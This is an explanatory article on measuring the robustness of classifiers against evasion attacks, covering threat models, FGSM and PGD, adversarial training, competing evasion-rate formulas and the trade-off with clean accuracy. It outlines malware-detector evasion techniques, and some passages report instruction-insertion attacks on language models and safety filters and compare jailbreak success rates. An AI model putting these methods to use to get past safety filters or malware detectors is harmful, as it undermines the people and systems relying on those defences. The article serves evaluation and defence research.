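# Evaluating the robustness of machine-learning classifiers: evasion rates and clean accuracy in defended and baseline models

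## Evasion attacks, defences and what an evaluation estimates

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier might label a photograph "panda", a malware detector labels a file "malicious" or "benign", and a safety filter labels a message to or from a chatbot "allow" or "block". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Developers judge them first by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly.

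In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker does not change the model or its training data, unlike in poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training. Many defences are said to prevent evasion. To test whether one does, an evaluator attacks both the defended model and an undefended baseline and compares the results.

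Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the two images side by side.

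Programs are harder to alter safely than photographs because a small change to a program's bytes can break it. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by injecting a short sequence of bytes into malicious files. The files still worked as malware, but a neural-network detector classified them as benign. The same sequence also worked at other positions in a file and in files from other malware families.

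Research on evasion attacks predates deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to generate adversarial examples for neural networks, and most of the literature dates from then.

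### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust applies to a particular attacker, and the threat model states that attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that without a threat model, such a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could refute it by replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon.

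NIST's official taxonomy likewise classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, with comments open until 18 December. The draft keeps this classification but concentrates on attacks on agents, which are systems that take actions as well as give answers. It also uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI". The definitions below follow the 2025 edition, which is the latest final version.

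An attacker may aim for any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, for one particular wrong answer. With a malware detector, the attacker usually wants malicious files to pass as benign and gains nothing from a false alarm.

The attacker's powers come down to how far an input may change. For images the limit is usually a distance. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered input, the attacker must keep

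$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice for $D$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change every pixel value in the image, but none by more than 8, or about 3% of the range.

Real attackers don't necessarily work this way. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Carlini and colleagues accept that distance budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a distance is exact enough to test against and a model that fails under a small one will almost certainly fail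 under more realistic conditions, though passing is much weaker evidence of robustness.

A distance makes little sense for malware, because the attacker has to preserve the program's behaviour. A change of any size will do if the program still runs and does its harm. *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a study of one malware detector, used changes such as padding a file's sections with harmless bytes and adding legitimate functions to the program's import list. Behaviour is harder to check than distance. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which examines attacks on Android malware detectors, calls the problem "far from being solved" and criticises earlier work for incomplete tests of whether the altered apps still functioned. An evaluator who counts a broken app as a successful evasion overstates the attacker's success.

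Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The black-box malware generators in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, use only the detector's verdict, "benign" or "malware". Even with this limited access, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Some evaluations include both kinds of attack. *Phantomware* (2026) used six white-box and five black-box techniques to alter malware step by step until the detector's malicious score fell below 0.5.

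Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume a white-box attacker. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker within the budget also withstands the black-box ones, but one that withstands every black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box attacker.

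### From one gradient step to many

White-box attacks on neural networks use the same methods as training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model's output for input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss, and how steeply the loss rises.

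The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with which Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image, uses only the direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient up or down by the full budget in one step. The proposed explanation for why such tiny changes suffice is that their effects add up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though the budget stays the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the combined effect is 3,072 times that of one average value. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of similar size, the typical effect of the noise is only about $\sqrt{3072}$,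 or 55, times that of one value.

Neural networks are not weighted sums, though, and the gradient at the original image describes the loss only nearby. FGSM follows it all the way to the edge of the budget regardless. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a standard attack. Its update is

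$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ is a projection that returns the input to the permitted region. In practice the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original input plus a random change within the budget.
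2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered input.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any value that has gone more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model misclassifies the result. If it doesn't, start again from another random point, as often as the computing budget permits.

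On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient's sign is positive every time, the first five steps move it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, and the seventh leaves it there. If the sign flips along the way because the other pixels have changed, the value moves back, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

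Gradient-based evasion also works on files, with some adjustment. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) used gradients to attack MalConv, a neural network that takes a file's raw bytes as input, and evaded it with few changes while keeping the malware functional.

### Adversarial training

The most studied defence puts these attacks inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, the developer attacks the current model, then updates its parameters on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. The next batch faces attacks on the updated model, and so on. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

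$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on those worst cases. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate the solution.

A model's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on attacked images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same single-step attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness against PGD.

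Training on PGD works better but takes more computation, because seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations for every parameter update. The network also has to be large enough, because some of the small ones that Mądry and colleagues trained this way gave every image the same label. The defended model usually loses some clean accuracy.

### The worst case, and why attacks only bound it

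What an evaluator wants to know is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For $N$ test items it is

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{x':\, D(x_i, x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big],$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's answer and the bracketed term is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Because of the minimum, a single evading input anywhere within the budget is enough to lose the item.

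This number is well defined but usually impractical to compute. A 32-by-32 colour image with a budget of 8 has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so that one image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

Sampling some of the versions at random is little help. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. The chance that a million random tests show even one failure is

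$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.0009995,$$

just under 0.1%. An even chance of seeing a failure would take about 693 million tests. So a million random tests will nearly always make this system look the same as one that never fails. An attacker, who searches for the failure instead of waiting to stumble on it, may find it quickly.

Evaluators therefore run attacks, and the evidence from an attack is one-sided. If the attack finds an evading input, the item is lost, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on that input. If the attack finds nothing, perhaps no evading input exists, or perhaps the search missed it. A failed attack by itself proves nothing. Writing $R_A(\epsilon)$ for the accuracy that remains under a particular attack $A$, we have

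$$R(\epsilon) \le R_A(\epsilon)$$

for every attack that stays within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and the lowest figure that any valid attack produces is the best estimate available from attacks.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much measured robustness can vary for a single model. Every row below is for the same adversarially trained network, with a budget of 8.

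| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained defended copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Testing with FGSM alone would have given an accuracy ten points higher than running PGD for 20 steps. If the evaluation had only reused attacks from an undefended network, the model would have seemed almost invulnerable. The lowest accuracy that these attacks reached was 45.8%, and other attacks might lower it further.

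Simple reasoning can sometimes show that a bound is loose. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give these identical images the same label, so it can classify only one class correctly. In a test set with ten equal classes, true robust accuracy could not exceed 10%.

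Mądry and colleagues found decent evidence that the bound from PGD is fairly tight for the networks they examined. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered closely together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse inputs might exist. This evidence does not automatically carry over to a new defence, which may make gradients useless to the attacker without removing the evading inputs (gradient masking). Evaluating such a defence requires an attack designed against it (an adaptive attack).

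In a comparison with a baseline model, almost all of this uncertainty is in the defended model's result. The undefended network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, dropped from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM alone, so its true robust accuracy at that budget is between 0 and 6.4%. Their defended network kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, and attacks alone cannot rule out any lower value. The measured advantage of the defence may therefore be far too large, but it can be too small by at most 6.4 points. Only a proof can establish a lower bound on the defended network's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is such a bound.

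## What an evasion rate counts

To score an attack, an evaluator runs the model on every test item before and after the alteration and checks both answers against the correct label. This sorts the items into four groups of sizes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the attack** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Wrong before the attack** | $c$ | $d$ |

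The four numbers add up to $N$, the size of the test set, and clean accuracy is $(a+b)/N$. The $b$ items are the evasions. The evasion rate is their share of the items that the model got right before the attack:

$$E = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) excludes items that the model already got wrong from the "attack success rate" of its image attacks, so that the rate reflects the attack and not the model's ordinary mistakes.

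Other researchers count every wrong answer after the attack and divide by the whole test set:

$$E_{\text{all}} = \frac{b+d}{N}.$$

This count includes the $d$ items, which the model got wrong even without an attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* and also call the result the attack success rate.

For a targeted attack, the evaluator counts the $t$ altered items on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The targeted success rate is

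$$T = \frac{t}{N},$$

or $t/(a+b)$ if the evaluator attacks only items that the model first got right. Dividing by all items can give the attacker free hits. If a tenth of the test items really belong to the target class and the evaluator leaves them in, a perfect classifier scores 10% with no attack at all.

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that pick an answer from a supplied list, and reports both how often an attack causes any wrong answer and how often it causes the one the attacker wanted. One attack inserts an instruction to choose a particular wrong answer. Of the items the model Bosun had answered correctly before this attack, it then got 47.9% wrong, but gave the attacker's answer on only 41.1%. For a filter that can only block or allow, the two rates are equal, because the only wrong answer for a message that should be blocked is "allow".

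### One name for several quantities

The terminology is also unsettled elsewhere, so a reader has to find the formula before using the number. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, divides by the number of items initially classified correctly and calls the result the "fooling rate" or "attack success rate", though it was originally called the "error rate". *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which concerns classifiers of radio signals, defines its "success rate" as a fraction of all test signals.

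*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* illustrates how much the choice of formula matters. In the part of the dataset sorted by malware family, a detector called EMBER caught 18,750 files before they were altered and missed 18,441 of those afterwards, an evasion rate of 98.4%. The all-items formula gives 92.5%, because EMBER missed 41,037 of all 44,347 altered files. But EMBER had already missed 25,597 of the originals, or 58%, so an attack that did nothing would score 58% on the all-items formula and zero on the evasion rate.

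Evasion rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an evaluator makes ten altered versions of each of 100 items, and exactly one version of each item evades the model. The attack then succeeds with 10% of the versions but on 100% of the items. Lan and colleagues define both kinds of rate. They tested four wordings of an instruction inserted into the input of a model called Jev. The wordings changed 22.2%, 31.6%, 23.0% and 15.2% of correct answers, an average of 23%. For 46.3% of correct answers, at least one wording succeeded. Robust accuracy measures the worst case, so it corresponds to the per-item rate. Comparing two models by that rate requires giving the attacker the same number of tries against each.

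Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a case where they hadn't. It comes from jailbreaking, where an attacker tries to get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. One study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method could pick the best of 392 responses to each request while the rival got a single response. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works once in a hundred times succeeds at least once with probability

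$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its computation out of the code they publish.

### From the evasion rate to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy counts the items that survive the attack as a share of the whole test set. The $a$ items survive. The $c$ items, wrong at first and right afterwards, need a decision. An attacker who wants a wrong answer would simply have left them alone, and making no change is always within the budget, so they count as errors. That leaves

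$$R_A = \frac{a}{N} = \frac{a+b}{N}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} = C\,(1-E),$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the same identity. They attack only the items that the model first got right, so the question of the $c$ items never comes up. Counted this way, errors over all items are just $1 - R_A$.

The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean items and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Its evasion rate, counted over the items it classified correctly before the attack, was therefore about $1 - 45.8/87.3$, or 47.5%. Its error rate over all items under attack was 54.2%. A paper could report either figure as the attack success rate, though they differ by nearly seven points.

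With two models the choice can change the winner. Take a test set of 1,000 items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 950 | 800 |
| Right before and after the attack | 600 | 560 |
| Evasions | 350 | 240 |
| Evasion rate | 36.8% | 30.0% |
| Errors over all items | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 60.0% | 56.0% |

Model B has the lower evasion rate, but model A gets 40 more items right under attack because B starts with fewer correct answers. To match A's robust accuracy, B would have to keep 600 of its 800 correct answers, an evasion rate of 25%.

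Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The evasion rate is the share of the model's correct answers that the attacker can overturn, which is useful for studying an attack or for checking whether a defence makes correct answers harder to change. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model gets right when the attacker may alter any of them, which is usually what someone choosing between two models wants to know. A model that is right on 10 inputs out of 1,000 and loses none of them to the attack has a perfect evasion rate of zero and a robust accuracy of 1%.

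### Comparing models on a common set

The two evasion rates don't even show whether B's correct answers are harder to overturn than A's, because the rates cover different items. A's rate includes items that B got wrong before any attack, and those may well be the hard ones.

Suppose A correctly classified all 800 items that B did, plus another 150. The totals in the table don't show how many of A's 350 losses to the attack were among the shared 800. If A lost 140 of the extra items, it lost 210 of the shared ones, and its evasion rate on those is 26.3%, lower than B's 30%. If A lost only 50 of the extra items, it lost 300 of the shared ones, and the rate is 37.5%.

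The solution is to compute the rates on a common set, the items that every compared model classifies correctly before the attack. Wang and colleagues do this so that errors the models already made don't count as successes for the attack. The choice of denominator also stops mattering, because every model has 100% clean accuracy on this set. The evasion rate then equals the error rate over all items in the set, and robust accuracy on the set is one minus that rate.

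However, a common set can't contain more items than the least accurate model gets right. For A and B, it has between 750 and 800 items, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Adding a third model that is right on only 500 would reduce the set to 500 items or fewer, and the evasion rates of A and B could change even though neither model had changed. Evasion rates from two papers that compare different groups of models are therefore still not comparable, even if each paper used a common set.

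The set of files used to calculate an evasion rate can be very small. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) kept only malware that all of its selected antivirus products detected before alteration, then dropped files for which no analysis came back, which left 530 files. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, had between 54 and 541 files per test. With so few files, chance alone can produce a sizeable difference between models.

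The items that remain are also easier than average. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found that seven networks all correctly classified 19,025 images, about 38% of the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They acknowledge that using only these images removes those that are hard for at least one network, and describe the result as a best-case analysis. In the example above, the common set excludes A's extra 150 items, so the results would be the same whether A classified 10 or 100 of them correctly under attack.

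Even these agreed-upon images vary a great deal. Ordinary noise or a change of contrast, without any attack, changed at least one network's answer on 9,615 of them. Ozbulak and colleagues also tested how often adversarial examples made on one network fooled another, and found that the choice of 1,000 source images could shift the success rate by up to 12.5%. So an evaluator who can attack only part of the common set should use the same part for every model and publish the list of items.

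A common-set evasion rate compares models only on the items they all classify correctly without an attack. It is therefore best reported with each model's clean and robust accuracy on the full test set, which show how often the model is correct without and with an attack.

### What makes an evasion valid

So far, every wrong answer after an attack has counted as an evasion. A wrong answer should not count if the attack changed the input's true class, made the input invalid, or exceeded its budget.

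Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three definitions of an adversarial example that researchers use. Let $c(x)$ be the true class of the original and $c(x')$ that of the altered input:

- **Prediction change:** the model's answer changes, $f(x') \ne f(x)$.
- **Error region:** the model's answer is wrong for the altered input, $f(x') \ne c(x')$.
- **Corrupted instance:** the model's answer differs from the true class of the original, $f(x') \ne c(x)$.

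The formulas above use the last of these, because the evaluator has a label only for the original. All three agree if the change is too small to alter the true class and the model classified the original correctly. If the attack turns a handwritten 3 into what anyone would read as an 8, a model that outputs "8" is correct, but the formulas still count this as an evasion.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that more than a quarter of the apparent evasions against a strong CIFAR-10 network were invalid. Under attack, the network classified 7,371 of 10,000 images correctly. The researchers showed people the other 2,629 and counted an image as valid if two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that test, 727 images were invalid. On 39% of those, the network and a majority of the people gave the same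 "wrong" answer.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% (7,371 of 9,273). Keeping them in the denominator and counting them as survivors would give 81.0%. Both figures may be too high, since an attack that kept those images valid might still have evaded the network on some of them.

Text has the same problem, because rewording a message can change its meaning. Lan and colleagues had two other language models answer each altered task without seeing the reference answer, and counted an evasion only if both still gave the original answer. They built the edits against Jev and then tried them on five other models. These are the success rates per item, with each model's denominator unchanged by the check:

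| Model | All apparent evasions | Evasions that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

Bosun looked like the most robust of the six models before the check, but afterwards it had the highest evasion rate of the five that the edits were not built for. The tasks include safety filtering, and on one format of a test of unsafe content, the check lowered the rate against Jev from 60% to 25%. The checked rates may be somewhat too low, because the check drops any edit that fools one of the checking models, even if a person would have understood it.

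With malware, the altered file must also remain harmful. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, separately reports the evasion rate among initially detected files and the share of successful evasions that preserve the original malicious behaviour. Multiplying the two gives the rate of working evasions, which is what matters to a defender. If 90% of detected files evade and 80% of those still work, that rate is 72%.

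Checking behaviour takes care because the same program can behave differently from one run to the next. For *Tarallo* (2025), researchers ran each original and each altered file five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching what a program does. They found that the altered files kept their function in 89% of cases and noted that variation between runs might explain some of the remaining differences. The evaluation in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* includes no such check. Its generators make only changes that are supposed to be harmless, but bugs can still break files, so the share of working malware that evaded EMBER may be lower than 98.4%.

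The budget is easier to enforce. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, include it in the formula, so an item counts as an evasion only if the model misclassifies the altered input and that input is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. This matters most for attacks that search for the smallest successful change without a fixed limit. Such an attack may fool the model on every item, but at a budget of 8, only changes of 8 or less count. The rest are failures and stay in the denominator.

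Attack software can crash, hang or return the file it was given, and researchers often drop these cases. The evasion rates in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) exclude files that the generator left unmodified. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports restarting a stalled batch once and then discarding its inputs and outputs. It also reports that one generator returned identical files for different inputs 332 times in the family-sorted part, and unaltered files 59 times. The researchers replaced these files.

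Dropping failed runs can change the evasion rate substantially. Suppose a detector catches 1,000 files before the attack. After the attack, 600 evade it and it still catches 250, while the attack software fails on the other 150. Dividing by all 1,000 gives an evasion rate of 60%. Dropping the failed runs gives 600 of 850, or 70.6%. If a repaired attack had succeeded on all 150, the rate would have been 75%. The 60% figure describes what this software achieved, but it treats 150 untested files as if the detector had withstood an attack on them. No single formula fixes that, so the evaluator should publish all three counts. Publishing them is particularly important when the software fails more often on the defended model than on the baseline, because dividing by all files then counts the extra failures as successes for the defence.

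Cinà and colleagues found some attacks that crash, and also large differences between versions of the same attack in different software libraries. They scored each version by how close it came to the best results of all the tested attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. An evaluator using the second version would have seen no error message, and the model would have seemed more robust.

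### When the clean originals are missing

An evasion rate requires the model's answer on each original, and sometimes the originals aren't available. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, met this problem while testing 36 image models. For some attacks they had only the altered images, so they took clean accuracy from a similar set of ordinary images and estimated the evasion rate from the relative drop in accuracy:

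$$E_{\text{approx}} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

They then checked the estimate on 19 attacks for which they did have the originals. Across all 684 model-attack combinations, the estimate was too low by an average of 3.09 percentage points.

The four groups show why. Accuracy on the altered images is $(a+c)/N$, because it includes the items that were wrong at first and became right by luck. With the true clean accuracy in place of the estimate, the formula gives

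$$E_{\text{approx}} = \frac{(a+b)-(a+c)}{a+b} = E - \frac{c}{a+b}.$$

Each time an attack happens to correct a wrong answer, it cancels one evasion. Zimmerli and colleagues give the same explanation. Their attacks included random changes and geometric masks laid over the image. These don't target a particular model's weaknesses, so they can easily turn a wrong answer into the right one. An attack that follows the gradient away from the correct label should correct wrong answers less often.

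Zimmerli and colleagues consider the estimate good enough for ranking models, and with an average error of three points it often will be. But the error tends to be larger for less accurate models, because they have more wrong answers that can become right by luck and fewer right answers to divide by. If a fifth of the initially wrong items became right in the earlier example, the estimated evasion rate would fall by one point for model A, from 36.8% to 35.8%, and by five points for the less accurate model B, from 30% to 25%.

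In EMBER's results, the drop in detections would give an estimated evasion rate of about 82%, but the actual rate was 98.4%. The estimate is too low because the detector caught 3,001 altered files that it had missed in their original form, nearly all of them from a generator built to fool a different detector. A substitute set that is easier or harder than the missing originals would add a further error in either direction.

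## Why clean accuracy must be reported beside robustness

A classifier that gives every input the same answer has an evasion rate of zero, because no alteration can change its answer. It is also useless, since on a test set with ten classes of equal size it is right only 10% of the time, attacked or not. Similarly, a malware detector that flagged every file as malicious would catch all altered malware, but its false-positive rate would be 100%.

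Such classifiers occur in practice. Some small networks learned to predict a single label for every input when Mądry and colleagues trained them on PGD examples, though ordinary training could have made them accurate.

Robustness is useful only if the model's answers are right. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that if a model is right on fewer than half of its inputs, making it more robust lowers its accuracy under noise. For example, if a two-class model is right on 40% of inputs and noise flips a random fifth of its answers, it loses 8 percentage points from right answers that become wrong and gains 12 from wrong answers that become right, which raises its accuracy to 44%. If its answers never flipped, its accuracy would stay at 40%.

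Robust accuracy shows that the constant classifier performs poorly, because it equals $C(1-E)$ and so can't exceed clean accuracy. But it measures performance when an attacker may alter every input. Most systems receive mainly unaltered inputs, and only clean accuracy measures performance on those.

### Natural errors and boundary errors

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie close enough to a wrong answer for the attacker to reach one within the budget. With $C$ for clean accuracy, $R$ for robust accuracy and $B$ for the boundary error,

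$$1 - R = (1 - C) + B.$$

The table applies this to the CIFAR-10 networks that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues attacked with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8 in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). TRADES is the training method Zhang and colleagues derived from their formula. The two kinds of regularisation are defences that discourage abrupt changes in the model's output.

| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
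|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 6.2% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 8.6% | 69.4% | 78.0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 19.3% | 59.4% | 78.7% |
| Adversarial training | 16.5% | 40.0% | 56.5% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 15.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% |

The two regularised networks have almost the same robust error, but the one trained with gradient regularisation makes more than twice as many errors on clean inputs. A reader who saw only the robust error in the last column would miss this difference.

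The natural error is also more trustworthy than the boundary error, because running the model on unaltered inputs measures it directly. The measured boundary error depends on the attack, and a better attack can only raise it.

An attacker can exploit a classifier's natural errors without altering any inputs. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. On average, this takes about 21 random images against Mądry and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, which has a clean accuracy of 95.2%, and about eight against their defended network, which has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises the natural error rate should be presumed to make a system less secure. One of them, Ian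 Goodfellow, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models.

TRADES has a training term for each part of the error. One term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the other penalises any difference between the model's output on an input and on its altered version. The developer chooses the weight of the second term. On Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, Yang and colleagues found that raising the weight from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Raising it to 6 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy.

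### Do the two aims have to conflict?

Defended models are usually less accurate on clean inputs than undefended ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with baselines of the same or a similar architecture. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable or whether better training could remove it.

Zhang and colleagues give a simple case in which the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that knows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but the attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong on half of the inputs with or without an attack, and its robust error of 50%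 is the lowest possible. The example is artificial because pushing an input into the next stripe also changes its correct label, so an evaluator who checked the altered inputs would reject these evasions as invalid.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a more realistic case. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

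- One reliable feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of $d$ weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on that average.

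An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move each weak feature towards the wrong class, shifting its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the reliable feature from $+1$ into $-1$, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right on 95% of inputs with or without an attack.

Could a cleverer classifier combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$,

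$$R \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

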